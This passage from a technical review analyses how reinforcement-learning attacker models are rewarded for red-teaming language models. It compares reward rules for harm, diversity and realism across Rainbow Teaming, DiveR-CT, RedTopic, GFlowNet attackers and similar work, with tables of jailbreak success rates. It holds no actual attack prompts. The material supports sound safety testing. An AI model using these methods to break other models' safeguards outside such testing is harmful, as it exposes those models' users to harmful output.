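A student project for a Stanford course in 2026 tested the weight on coverage itself. The attacker and the target were both versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and each attack was a conversation of three turns. A classifier sorted the conversations into a 10×10 grid, with ten categories of risk and ten attack styles taken from Rainbow Teaming. The reward was

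$$R = R_{\text{success}} + \alpha R_{\text{cov}} - 0.05\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $R_{\text{success}}$ was 1 if the judge found a harmful response in any turn. The coverage bonus $R_{\text{cov}}$ was 1 for the first success in a cell and 0 for every later visit. The students trained with PPO, which compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. Each run had 500 training conversations, and the students then froze the attacker and evaluated it on 500 more.

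| Coverage weight $\alpha$ | Success rate | Cells with a success in training | Cells with a success in evaluation | Successes in the two most common cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.4% | 35 | 24 | 64.1% |
| 0.1 | 74.8% | 22 | 16 | 59.6% |
| 0.3 | 34.6% | 22 | 8 | 83.2% |
| 0.5 | 67.6% | 39 | 25 | 52.4% |
| 0.7 | 91.6% | 28 | 18 | 85.8% |
| 0.9 | 76.4% | 45 | 28 | 31.4% |

(For $\alpha = 0.5$, a more detailed breakdown in the same project gives 28 cells in evaluation instead of 25.)

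Coverage was broadest at the highest coverage weight, but it did not rise steadily with the weight. With small weights, the attacker covered fewer cells than with no coverage reward. At a weight of 0.7, it succeeded as often as it did without the reward, but its successes were more concentrated.

The coverage bonus has less influence than its weight suggests. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the attacker reached 45 new cells in 500 conversations, so it earned an average bonus of 0.08 per conversation, while each success earned 1. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the average bonus was 0.004. The bonus also becomes harder to earn during training, because the attacker reaches the easiest cells first.

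In every run, the final attacker succeeded in 6 to 17 fewer cells than the attacker had reached during training. The students attribute this to a bonus that rewards finding a cell but not returning to it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the run without any bonus still lost 11 cells. They also point out that an attacker changes during training, so it visits more cells in total than any one version of it can reproduce.

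A penalty was added to keep the attacker from exploiting a few cells. Once a cell had at least eight attempts, and more than half of the last eight had succeeded, each further visit got a coverage score of $-p$ instead of 0. The results below are for $p = 0.5$.

| Coverage weight $\alpha$ | Success rate without penalty | Success rate with penalty | Cells without penalty | Cells with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
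| 0.1 | 74.8% | 0.2% | 16 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 34.6% | 94.6% | 8 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 67.6% | 85.6% | 25 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 91.6% | 90.4% | 18 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 76.4% | 71.8% | 28 | 8 |

At weights of 0.3 and 0.5, the penalty also reduced the difference between training and evaluation to three cells. The penalised attackers visited slightly fewer cells in training but could still succeed in most of them at the end.

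### Geometry or unstable training

The students conclude that their two best penalised runs lie on a frontier that no constant coverage weight can reach. They base this on a plot of success rate against the number of "reliable" cells, those where more than 70% of attempts succeed. With the penalty, the run at $\alpha = 0.5$ had a success rate of 85.6% and 30 reliable cells, and the run at $\alpha = 0.3$ had 94.6% and 11 cells. The best runs without the penalty had 91.4% and 23 cells ($\alpha = 0$) and 91.6% and 17 cells ($\alpha = 0.7$).

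The constant weights missed these two points, but not because the points are unsupported. An unsupported point is beaten on every score by some mixture of other options, and neither of these is. The attacker with a 94.6% success rate had the highest success rate of all the project's attackers, so it should score highest under a reward for success alone. Yet the run with exactly that reward reached only 91.4%. The attacker with 30 reliable cells had more than any other, and its weighted sum is the highest whenever one reliable cell is worth more than about 0.8 percentage points of success.

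The students call their frontier concave, which means it bulges outward, since the scores are to be maximised. A weighted sum can reach every point on a frontier of this shape, given the right weights.

Two explanations are more likely. The training reward and the plot may measure different things, because the bonus counts discoveries the attacker makes as it changes during training, while the plot counts cells in which the finished attacker is reliable. Training may also have often failed to find the best attacker for the reward.

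The project has only one training run for each setting, and several of its results suggest that training was very unstable. At $\alpha = 0.3$ without the penalty, the attacker succeeded in 91.0% of conversations after 300 training conversations but in 34.6% after 500. Without a coverage bonus ($\alpha = 0$), the success rate rose from 57.0% to 91.4% over the same period. A weight of 0.3 therefore gave a much higher success rate than 0 after 300 conversations and a much lower one after 500.

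The size of the penalty had an equally erratic effect. At $\alpha = 0.5$, penalties of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 gave success rates of 85.6%, 1.6%, 0.2% and 67.6%. The incentives alone don't explain this order. With a penalty of 1, a success in an overused cell still earned 0.5 more than a failure elsewhere, yet the attacker almost stopped succeeding. With a penalty of 4, a success in an overused cell earned 1 less than a failure elsewhere, but the attacker succeeded much more often.

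Introducing the bonus late didn't help either. The students took the attacker trained without a bonus as it was after 300 conversations, then trained it for the remaining 200 with a coverage weight of 0.1. In a partial evaluation of 102 conversations, this attacker succeeded 3.9% of the time and in only four cells.

The students accept that differences below about 10 percentage points may be noise, but they consider the largest ones well beyond it. Without repeated runs they had no way to measure the noise. The three identical runs by Tava described earlier, which ended with first-attempt success rates of 73%, 58% and 81%, give some idea of its size, though with a different attacker and training method. With that much variation, it would take about 21 runs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points at the usual 5% significance level. (This is only a rough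 guide, since three runs are too few for a good estimate of the spread.)

Unstable training can produce the same pattern as a dent in the front. If each run ends at some random distance below the best achievable result, a sweep of six weights will leave gaps where good attackers exist. Repeating the sweep should eventually fill these gaps. If a dent causes the gap, runs that reach the optimum will keep landing on either side of it.

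*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* has the same limitation. NVIDIA's researchers trained Qwen3-8B to attack other models, then added a diversity term that rewarded attacks for differing from a fixed set written by the untrained model. The diversity and success terms had equal weight. In one configuration, with Qwen3-8B as both target and judge and one pass through the training data, the success rate fell slightly on the training goals but rose on new goals, and the successful attacks became more varied than those of the untrained model.

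In another configuration, with Gemma 3 as target and judge and three passes through the data, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded. The same settings had worked best without the diversity term. The cause could be the target, the judge, the length of training or chance, since the two configurations differ in all three settings and each result comes from a single run.

It is also unclear what "equal weight" meant in practice. The reward for a successful attack is 1.0 in the main text but 0.2 in the appendix on diversity. If the success rate was 50% and the diversity score had a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the earlier example, harm would have had ten times the influence of diversity with a reward of 1.0, and twice the influence with a reward of 0.2. Each group contained only five attacks, so at a success rate of 10%, 59% of groups would have had no successful attacks.

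The design of the term could also have contributed, because an attacker can score well by repeating one strange text, as long as it is unlike the reference attacks. The researchers didn't have the computing power to try other weights.

### Changing the training data instead

An experiment that didn't change any reward weights shows the clearest trade-offs between success, diversity and realism. Hu and colleagues trained the Jailbreak-Zero attacker with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely. In the basic version, the preferred attack had drawn a harmful response in all five attempts and the rejected one in three or fewer.

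To increase diversity, they started with a larger pool of pairs and removed near-duplicates until 2,000 per safety policy remained. They measured diversity as the average number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful attacks for each policy. To increase fidelity, which measures how closely attacks resemble real users' prompts, they added pairs in which both attacks succeeded but the preferred one read more like a real prompt.

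| Training pairs for each policy | Policies covered, of 14 | Average success rate | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained attacker) | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| 2,000 basic pairs | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| 2,000 chosen from 3,000 for variety | 13 | 54.9% | 216 | 0.441 |
| 2,000 chosen from 5,000 for variety | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| 2,000 basic and 500 for fidelity | 12 | 53.5% | 174 | 0.520 |
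| 2,000 basic and 1,000 for fidelity | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| 2,000 chosen from 5,000 and 1,000 for fidelity | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Unlike the changes in the coverage sweep, these mostly had the intended effect. Choosing from 5,000 pairs for variety nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by 3.7 percentage points. Adding 1,000 fidelity pairs raised fidelity by 28%, but lowered the success rate by 5.3 points and slightly reduced the number of topics. The differences in coverage are less informative because they come from a single policy crossing the threshold.

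The last attacker in the table also allows a rough check for a dent. It had a fidelity of 0.506, 321 topics and a success rate of 48.4%. An average of the most diverse attacker and the most realistic one, weighted to match that fidelity, would have about 240 topics and a success rate of 51.5%. The average has a higher success rate but covers fewer topics, so a weighted sum with enough emphasis on diversity would score the actual attacker higher. The check is approximate because attacks pooled from two attackers can cover more topics than the average of their separate counts.

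Hu and colleagues also changed a weight without any training. While the untrained attacker wrote, they blended its probabilities for the next token with those of a model of real users' prompts:

$$(1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, \pi_{\mathcal{D}}$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.1 to 0.2, fidelity rose from 0.475 to 0.483 to 0.498, while the average success rate fell from 21.1% to 18.9% to 12.6% and the number of topics fell from 196 to 189 to 176. The gain in realism was small compared with the drop in success rate. All three results come from the same attacker, with 20,000 attacks per policy, so differences between training runs can't explain the changes.

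## Products, thresholds and constraints in place of sums

A developer who wants attacks like C, with middling scores for both harm and realism, can change the rule that combines the scores. The simplest change is to multiply the scores instead of adding them, so that an attack that scores zero on any measure gets no reward, however well it does on the others.

### Rules that favour balanced attacks

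With A at (0.95, 0.10), B at (0.10, 0.95) and C at (0.45, 0.45), the product $h\,r$ is 0.095 for A and B and 0.2025 for C. C therefore wins with the same scores that made it lose under every weighted sum. This happens because a product is a sum on a different scale:

$$\log(h\,r) = \log h + \log r$$

Logarithms stretch the low end of the scale. A moves to (−0.05, −2.30), B to (−2.30, −0.05) and C to (−0.80, −0.80). The midpoint between A and B is now (−1.18, −1.18), which is worse than C on both scores, so C no longer lies in a dent. With weights, the product becomes $h^w r^{1-w}$, and C has the largest product for $w$ between about 0.33 and 0.67. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea outside red teaming by transforming the rewards before adding them, so that the sum works like a logical "and".

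Rescaling the scores can also make C lose to A and B again. Beutel and colleagues, who multiply four scores, rescale one of them to the range from 0.5 to 1 because rewards close to zero hurt training. If a developer did this to both harm and realism, A and B would each get 0.975 × 0.55 ≈ 0.536, while C would get 0.725² ≈ 0.526.

The harmonic mean, $2hr/(h+r)$, penalises low scores more heavily than the product does. It gives A and B 0.18 and C 0.45.

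The Chebyshev rule measures how far each attack falls short of an ideal point $z$, such as perfect scores of (1, 1), and selects the attack whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_x \; \max_k \; w_k\,\big(z_k - s_k(x)\big)$$

With equal weights, C wins because its largest shortfall is 0.55, compared with 0.90 for both A and B. This is the same as ranking attacks by the lower of their two scores. C wins when the weight on harm is between about 0.38 and 0.62, and A wins above that.

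The Chebyshev rule can select any Pareto-optimal attack. Weighting each score by the reciprocal of the attack's shortfall on that score selects that attack. All its weighted shortfalls then equal 1, so a rival could beat it only by coming closer to the ideal on every score, which would mean dominating it. Tran, Hoang and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions* that the rule covers the whole front, but they assume a convex problem. The argument above doesn't need convexity, as long as the ideal point is better than the attack on every score.

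The rule has practical drawbacks. It can't separate (0.45, 0.45) from (0.45, 0.60) at equal weights, because both have the same largest shortfall. Training on it can also be unstable, according to *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026), a robotics paper that switches to a smoother version when the objectives conflict. And nobody knows the best attainable scores in advance. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) uses a moving estimate of them, so the reward for the same behaviour can change during training.

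All these rules have a cost, which the next table shows for equal weights.

| Rule | Score a balanced attack needs on both measures to beat A and B | Realism an attack with a harm score of 0.95 needs to beat C |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.525 | none |
| Product | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Chebyshev | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The rules that can select the weakest balanced attacks also require the most realism from severe attacks. A has a realism score of 0.10, so it ranks below C under every rule except the sum. An evaluator who worries about determined criminals might consider A the most important of the three.

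A KL penalty softens this only a little. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a reference model that writes all three families equally often, an attacker trained on the product would write A about twice in 100,000 attempts, and one trained on the equally weighted sum would write C about 30 times.

### Gates and constraints

A gate keeps the sum but pays part of it only to attacks that pass a test. If realism counts only when harm exceeds a threshold $\eta$, the reward is

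$$R = w\,h + (1-w)\,r \cdot \mathbf{1}[h > \eta]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the attack passes and 0 if it doesn't. With $\eta = 0.4$, A still gets $0.10 + 0.85w$ and C still gets 0.45, but B gets only $0.10w$. Without competition from B, C wins whenever the weight on harm is below about 0.41. The threshold has to lie between 0.10 and 0.45, since a lower one readmits B and a higher one excludes C. With a threshold in this range, no weights select B, the realistic attack that does little harm.

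A constraint takes harm out of the sum, and the attacker maximises realism among attacks with a harm score of at least $d$. It selects B if $d$ is at most 0.10, C if $d$ is between 0.10 and 0.45, and A if $d$ is higher, up to 0.95. Like the Chebyshev rule, a constraint can select any Pareto-optimal attack, apart from ties. The developer can do this by setting $d$ to that attack's harm score, because any more realistic attack that met the threshold would dominate it. But each threshold selects only one of the three families, so a developer who trains a single attacker still has to guess which threshold matters.

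### Scoring each attack or scoring the averages

These calculations apply the rule to each attack separately. Applying the product to the policy's average scores changes the winner, as also happens with the lower of the two scores. An even mix of A and B gets 0.525² ≈ 0.276, while always writing C gets 0.2025. If the attacker earns the product for each attack, the mix averages 0.095 and C wins. According to *AETDICE* (2026), nonlinear rules in general can lead to different best policies in the two cases.

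Calculus shows why C loses when the rule applies to averages. If the policy's average scores are $\bar h$ and $\bar r$, writing a little more of attack $x$ changes their product according to

$$\bar r\,h(x) + \bar h\,r(x)$$

This is a weighted sum in which each score's weight is the current average of the other score. At the even mix the two weights are equal, so C scores lower than A and B, as before. Maximizing the product of averages can therefore set the proportions of A and B, which a fixed weighted sum can't do, but it still leaves C out.

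A constraint has the same weakness if it applies only to averages. Suppose the average harm score must be at least 0.4. A policy that writes A in 35% of its attempts and B in the rest meets this requirement and has an average realism of 0.65, compared with 0.45 for always writing C.

The Chebyshev rule has the same problem. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a smooth version of the rule reaches every Pareto-optimal combination of averages among policies that satisfy safety constraints, but no Pareto-optimal policy in the example writes C.

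*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends scoring averages when the user benefits from many runs of a policy, and scoring each outcome when the user benefits from a single run. A red team runs its attacker thousands of times, which seems to favour averages. But averages don't show whether any single attack is both harmful and realistic, which a developer who fixes weaknesses one by one may need to know. Scoring each attack, however, makes it optimal to write only C, which exposes one weakness, while the mix of A and B exposes two.

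When an attack unfolds over a conversation, the rule can apply to each turn or to the conversation as a whole. *It's a matter of timescale* recommends applying it to each turn when a bad combination of scores matters at a particular moment. Suppose a conversation opens with a realistic, harmless question, scoring (0, 0.9), and ends with a blatant harmful request, scoring (0.9, 0). The product is zero on both turns, but averaging the scores across turns before multiplying gives 0.2025. Multiplying on each turn would therefore train the attacker away from gradual attacks.

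Most training programs compute a reward for each attack, so a developer who multiplies scores will normally get the version that favours C.

### Multiplying four scores

Beutel and colleagues made the case for products in red teaming in 2024. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{style}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

The second term, the attack's similarity to an example written for the same goal, applies only to the attacker's first attempt at that goal. The style term applies only to later attempts. Under an equally weighted sum, a failed attack could still earn most of the reward from the other terms. Beutel and colleagues report that multiplying the terms was the most effective way to stop the attacker from giving up on one of its objectives, but they don't publish a comparison with a sum.

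They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, with three runs per method, and tested them on 654 new goals with ten attempts at each. The "moderation" column gives the share of attempts that drew a response above the moderation classifier's threshold, and the "goal" column gives the share that met the goal's own criterion.

| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Moderation | Goal |
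|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | not given |
| Harm reward only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Added novelty rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Product, single attempts | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Product, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| Product, several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

The attackers trained on products did better than the one with added novelty rewards, but their rewards also included a question about each goal and similarity to an example. The novelty attacker's success rate varied by 42 percentage points around its average, so the gap in success means little. In a separate test with one run per version, an attacker without the similarity term did about as well as the one trained only on harm, so multiplication alone evidently didn't preserve variety.

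The most informative result comes from a product in which one factor, the success term, is an average of two judges' scores. An attack that scores 0.9 on moderation and 0 on the goal therefore still gets 0.45 for success. The attackers neglected the goal question, as described earlier, which the product was supposed to prevent. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplying the two judges' scores but report no test of it. That might have failed for a different reason, because so few attacks met the goal's criterion that the product would have been close to zero almost everywhere, leaving the attacker little to learn from.

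In the prompt injection experiments, which used only the goal question, the trained attackers met the goal in 32% to 42% of attempts. Because the task was different, this result doesn't establish whether the averaging caused the neglect.

### Harmonic means in RedTopic

Ding and colleagues combine harm $t$, topic diversity $d$ and consistency with the starting text $c$ in two steps. They take the harmonic mean of harm and topic diversity, then the harmonic mean of the result and consistency. This simplifies to

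$$\frac{4}{\dfrac{1}{t} + \dfrac{1}{d} + \dfrac{2}{c}}$$

The 2 in the denominator is a hidden weight that counts consistency twice. The lowest score usually affects the reward most, though. Suppose harm is 0.8, consistency is 0.4 and topic diversity is 0.14, which is about the average for RedTopic's successful attacks on GPT-4o. A 10% improvement in topic diversity raises the reward by about 5%, while the same improvement in harm raises it by less than 1%. If the reward were a product of the scores, either improvement would raise it by 10%.

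The reward also includes a threshold for the diversity of words and sentences. If the harmonic mean of the two diversity scores is 0.4 or less, the rest of the reward is multiplied by that mean. Above 0.4, the mean has no effect. An attack that moves from just below the threshold to just above it gets about 2.5 times the reward. Ding and colleagues found that the threshold worked best near the level the attacker reached. Topic diversity stayed about the same at every threshold they tried, which suggests that more varied wording doesn't lead to more varied topics.

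The combined score is one of four rewards, alongside readability, the KL penalty and a bonus for novel tokens. Ordinary PPO adds rewards before estimating advantages. MOPPO, the variant Ding and colleagues propose, estimates and normalises an advantage for each reward, then takes a weighted sum with randomly drawn weights. The weights on the combined score and readability are always in a 3 to 1 ratio, and only their size relative to the other two weights varies.

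Replacing MOPPO with PPO lowered the average success rate only slightly, from 23.6% to 21.4%, but the variation around that average rose from 7.7 to 15.9 percentage points. This is evidence that MOPPO makes training steadier, though it doesn't test the harmonic mean.

In another ablation, Ding and colleagues changed how the reward combined its scores. When they trained on all the scores separately, the diversity scores dominated harm and readability. When they merged all six scores into one harmonic mean, training favoured the easier ones. They conclude that harmonic means work best for scores that compete, such as harm and topic diversity. These comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the combination rule, but they also change which scores MOPPO normalises separately and how much weight each one gets.

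A final experiment separates the benefit of the topic score from that of the other changes. Ding and colleagues added the topic score to two earlier attackers, DiveR-CT and CALM, and gave it the same weight as the attackers' other diversity terms. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the average topic diversity of the successes.

| Attacker, against GPT-4o | Success rate | Topic diversity | Success × diversity |
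|---|---|---|---|
| DiveR-CT | 79.9% | 0.017 | 1.35% |
| DiveR-CT with topic score | 48.1% | 0.048 | 2.31% |
| CALM | 82.7% | 0.011 | 0.88% |
| CALM with topic score | 51.8% | 0.036 | 1.88% |
| RedTopic | 23.6% | 0.136 | 3.23% |

Adding the score closed 51% of DiveR-CT's gap to RedTopic and 43% of CALM's. The rest of each gap could come from the harmonic mean, MOPPO, the consistency term or starting from Reddit posts. The consistency term alone has a large effect, since RedTopic's success rate was 61.8% and its topic diversity 0.028 without it.

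The measure in the last column is also a product, so it favours balanced attackers, just as a product reward does. An evaluator who cared mainly about the success rate would choose CALM.

### Rewarding diversity only in successful attacks

If harm is a yes/no flag, multiplying it by a diversity score has the same effect as a gate, giving failed attacks a reward of 0 and successful ones their diversity score. When every attack in a group fails, the attacker is no longer rewarded for diversity alone, but it also gets no training signal from that group.

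The cleaner comparisons of sums and products come from outside red teaming. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained reasoning models to give shorter answers. When they added a length score $S$ to the task reward $R$, the models quickly shortened their answers and did worse on the task, whatever the weight. When they multiplied the two, task performance kept improving. The effect of a small change in length explains the difference:

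$$\frac{\partial (R + \lambda S)}{\partial S} = \lambda, \qquad \frac{\partial (R\,S)}{\partial S} = R$$

The sum gives a shorter answer the same bonus whether it is right or wrong, while the product makes the bonus proportional to the answer's quality. *SAIL-RL* (2025) also compares the two rules, in models that answer questions about images, and a product beat an average by 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points on three benchmarks.

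In both cases one score is much easier to earn than another. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves that rules that treat all rewards equally can make training drift toward the easier reward. Training a red-team attacker could drift in a similar way if the attacker can raise its diversity score without attacking.

CoFiBreak's gate comes closest to a clean test of a threshold in red teaming. Song and colleagues give diversity rewards to an attack only if its harm score exceeds 0.45 and it has the right format. They still add up the normalised scores for attacks that pass, so the gate changes which attacks enter the weighted sum but doesn't replace the sum. They varied the threshold and kept the other settings the same, again testing on 30 behaviours.

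| Harm threshold | Success per attempt | Behaviours broken, of 30 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 41.3% | 26 | 0.321 |
| 0.3 | 62.7% | 28 | 0.270 |
| 0.45 | 66.7% | 28 | 0.259 |
| 0.6 | 56.7% | 26 | 0.268 |

Without the gate, the attacker produced more varied attacks but succeeded much less often. The diversity score covers all five attempts, including failures, so the extra variety may come largely from attacks that didn't work.

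Song and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between runs. If they vary as much as those of Tava's three identical runs, a gap of 25 points between two single runs is only about 1.5 standard deviations. The direction of the effect agrees with the experiments on length, but its size is uncertain.

The gate also favors detailed responses, because the harm rubric scores them higher. A leaked phone number or a slur scores little more than 0.5 at best, so with a slightly lower risk rating it would fall below the threshold and the attack would lose its diversity reward.

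Near the threshold, the incentives can reverse. An attack that fails the test gets a diversity advantage of zero, while an attack that passes gets a negative advantage if it is less varied than the others that passed. An unoriginal attack with a harm score of 0.46 can therefore get a lower total than one with a score of 0.44. *CONCUR* (2026) reports a related problem in other kinds of training, where gated rewards sometimes conflicted with the ranking set by the main reward. It concludes that neither keeping nor dropping the gated rewards was satisfactory, and proposes adjusting them to be consistent with the main reward.

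### Harm as a constraint

DiveR-CT takes harm out of the quantities to maximise. Zhao and colleagues train the attacker to maximise novelty, along with the usual bonus for randomness and KL penalty, while keeping harm and readability above set levels. Leaving out readability, and writing $N$ for the rest of the reward, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,N + \lambda\,(h - d)\,\big]$$

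The training program raises $\lambda$ when average harm is below the threshold $d$ and lowers $\lambda$ when average harm is above $d$. Zhao and colleagues first write the constraint for every attack but enforce it only on average.

At any moment, the attacker maximises a weighted sum in which $\lambda$ is the weight on harm. If realism replaced $N$ and the threshold were 0.4, $\lambda$ would settle at 1, where A and B tie at 1.05 and C scores 0.90. The constraint would fix the proportions of A and B but leave C out.

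It also doesn't fully achieve its stated purpose of treating a harm score of 0.96 like one of 0.83. While $\lambda$ is positive, the higher score still earns $0.13\lambda$ more. Treating the two scores equally would require capping each attack's harm score.

The adjustable weight gives much better control over the success rate. With thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, DiveR-CT's attacker succeeded in 48.5%, 68.6% and 86.9% of attempts. DiveR-CT extends the curiosity-driven attacker of Hong and colleagues, which uses a fixed weight. That earlier attacker's success rate dropped sharply against two better-defended Llama models. DiveR-CT succeeded more often against both and still produced more varied attacks. Its successes also held up better when the responses were judged by a second classifier that the attacker had not trained against.

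DiveR-CT also changes its predecessor's novelty reward, comparing each attack with its 16 nearest neighbours instead of all past attacks. One ablation gave the old attacker this new reward. The diversity columns are Vendi scores, which rise with the effective number of different items in a set.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity of wording | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, old novelty reward | 44.4% | 0.767 | 0.083 |
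| Fixed weight, new novelty reward | 48.1% | 0.848 | 0.102 |
| Constraints, new novelty reward | 48.5% | 0.969 | 0.128 |

The attackers in the last two rows have nearly the same success rate and use the same novelty reward, and the constraints account for more than half of the total gain in both kinds of diversity. Constraining readability as well made little difference in a separate test, so most of that gain probably comes from the way DiveR-CT handles harm. This is the best evidence for the constraint, and it comes from three runs of each attacker.

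However, a constraint on the average has the same optimum as a weighted sum with the right fixed weight, at least while the other scores stay the same. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from attacks that no weighted sum can select. It more likely comes from changing the weight on harm during training, which lets the attacker pursue novelty whenever harm is high enough.

Later comparisons are less clear. *RedRFT*, which runs both attackers on shared code, also reports that DiveR-CT did better. But its general formula still maximises harm and constrains only the text's readability, so the comparison may not test a constraint on harm. Ding and colleagues ran both attackers against seven targets and scored them by success multiplied by topic diversity. DiveR-CT scored higher on three targets, lower on three and tied on one. Neither attacker's reward included a topic score, so DiveR-CT used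 the freedom it gained from weaker pressure for harm to vary words and sentences.

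## Searching for many attacks at once

All the rules described so far rank attacks against one another, so the choice of rule determines which attack ranks highest. A developer can reduce the effect of that choice by searching for a collection of attacks. The search can compare each attack only with others of its kind, or it can include some lower-reward attacks in its output.

### Archives

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, store attacks in a grid with ten categories of harm along one side and ten attack styles along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one attack. After filling the grid with starting attacks, the program repeats six steps:

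1. Pick a stored attack at random as the parent.
2. Pick a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current attack is weak.
3. Have a language model rewrite the parent for that cell, first for its category of harm and then for its style.
4. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the parent's.
5. Send it to the target, and have a judge compare the response with the one that the cell's current attack drew.
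6. Keep whichever attack drew the worse response.

The model that rewrites the attacks isn't trained during the search, so only the attacks stored in the grid improve. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the stored attacks successful against each of two Llama chat models. The search did worse when it wrote every attack from scratch or rewrote attacks only within their own cell. An attack from one cell is apparently a useful starting point for an attack in another.

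An archive can keep both A and C. If A is a role play and C is a false claim of authority, they occupy different cells, and C stays in the archive until a better attack of its own kind replaces it. If they share a cell and the judge compares only harm, A replaces C because its harm score is 0.95 and C's is 0.45. A weighted sum of harm and realism would keep C instead of A when the weight on harm is below about 0.41. But if B shares the cell too, C loses at every weight, as before.

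One remedy is to let a cell hold more than one attack. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every attack whose harm score exceeds 0.6. Against Ministral, a model with 8 billion parameters, it stored about 10,400 attacks, compared with 100 for the original method, though these still came from a single grid. This threshold would exclude C, whose harm score is only 0.45. A cell could instead keep every attack that no other attack in it dominates, so A, B and C could all stay.

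### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, brought the method to red teaming. For each attack $x$, the training program reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \big(\log Z + \log \pi(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

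where $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible attacks. The loss is zero for every attack only if $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z$. An attacker that writes one attack too often therefore has a positive loss, even if that attack has the highest reward.

With equal weights on harm and realism, A and B each have a reward of 0.525 and C has 0.45, which add up to 1.50. C's share is $0.45/1.50 = 30\%$, and A and B get 35% each. Changing the weights only moves probability between A and B, because their rewards add up to 1.05 whatever the weights are. If the reward is the product of harm and realism, C gets 52% and A and B get 24% each, whereas an attacker that maximised the product would write only C.

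These shares depend on using the reward as it stands. Most rewards are too flat for that, since an attacker would spend much of its time on weak attacks, and developers usually sharpen them by raising them to a power. C's share then falls quickly:

| Power | A and B, each | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 45% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 49% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.02% |

Lee and colleagues tried raising the harm score to powers from 1 to 100. Depending on the power, the attacker lost either much of its variety or much of its success.

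A GFlowNet has the same optimum as ordinary training with a KL penalty if its reward is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{h(x)/\beta}$, as in *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025). C's share at the optimum then depends on $\beta$ as described earlier. The practical difference is in training, where a GFlowNet can reuse stored attacks from any source, so a rare success can keep influencing the attacker long after the attacker has stopped generating it.

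The calculation for A, B and C also assumes that each family has equally many possible wordings. A GFlowNet gives probability to every text with a positive reward, and nearly all possible texts are gibberish. If gibberish scores 0.2 for harm and outnumbers real attacks by a thousand to one, more than 99% of the samples will be gibberish. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. The harm classifier scored gibberish at around 0.2 to 0.3, and GFlowNets trained on the harm score alone found no successful attacks.

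Lee and colleagues discourage gibberish by multiplying the harm score by the text's probability under a reference model, with each raised to its own power. The two factors are very hard to balance. In one of their examples, two grammatical attacks are about equally harmful, but the longer one has a reward about $e^{57}$ times smaller because its probability under the reference model is lower.

They therefore add a second stage. They collect every attack from the first stage that passes a threshold on harm and another on likelihood, then train a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the whole collection. Each stored attack counts equally, no matter how far it exceeds the thresholds. Against Gemma 2B, this raised the success rate from 12% to 85%. An attacker trained by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, succeeded 98% of the time against the same target, but it wrote almost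 identical attacks, which failed completely on nine of ten other models. Attacks from the two-stage attacker worked on all ten, with success rates from 23% to 77%.

*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the two-stage method with newer models and extended it to Turkish. Before the GFlowNet stage, the attacker succeeded 8% of the time and its attacks had an average similarity of 0.62. After both stages, the success rate was 79% and the similarity 0.54. Reinforcement learning usually makes attacks more alike, so it is encouraging that similarity fell while the success rate rose, but Ozcam and colleagues still consider the similarity too high.

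Replacing Qwen3Guard with Llama Guard as the judge increased success and reduced variety in Turkish, but had the opposite effect in English. The results don't show how much each stage contributed.

Kwon and colleagues attribute much of the remaining narrowness to the difficulty of estimating $Z$. They compare attacks in pairs instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_1, x_2) = \left(\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

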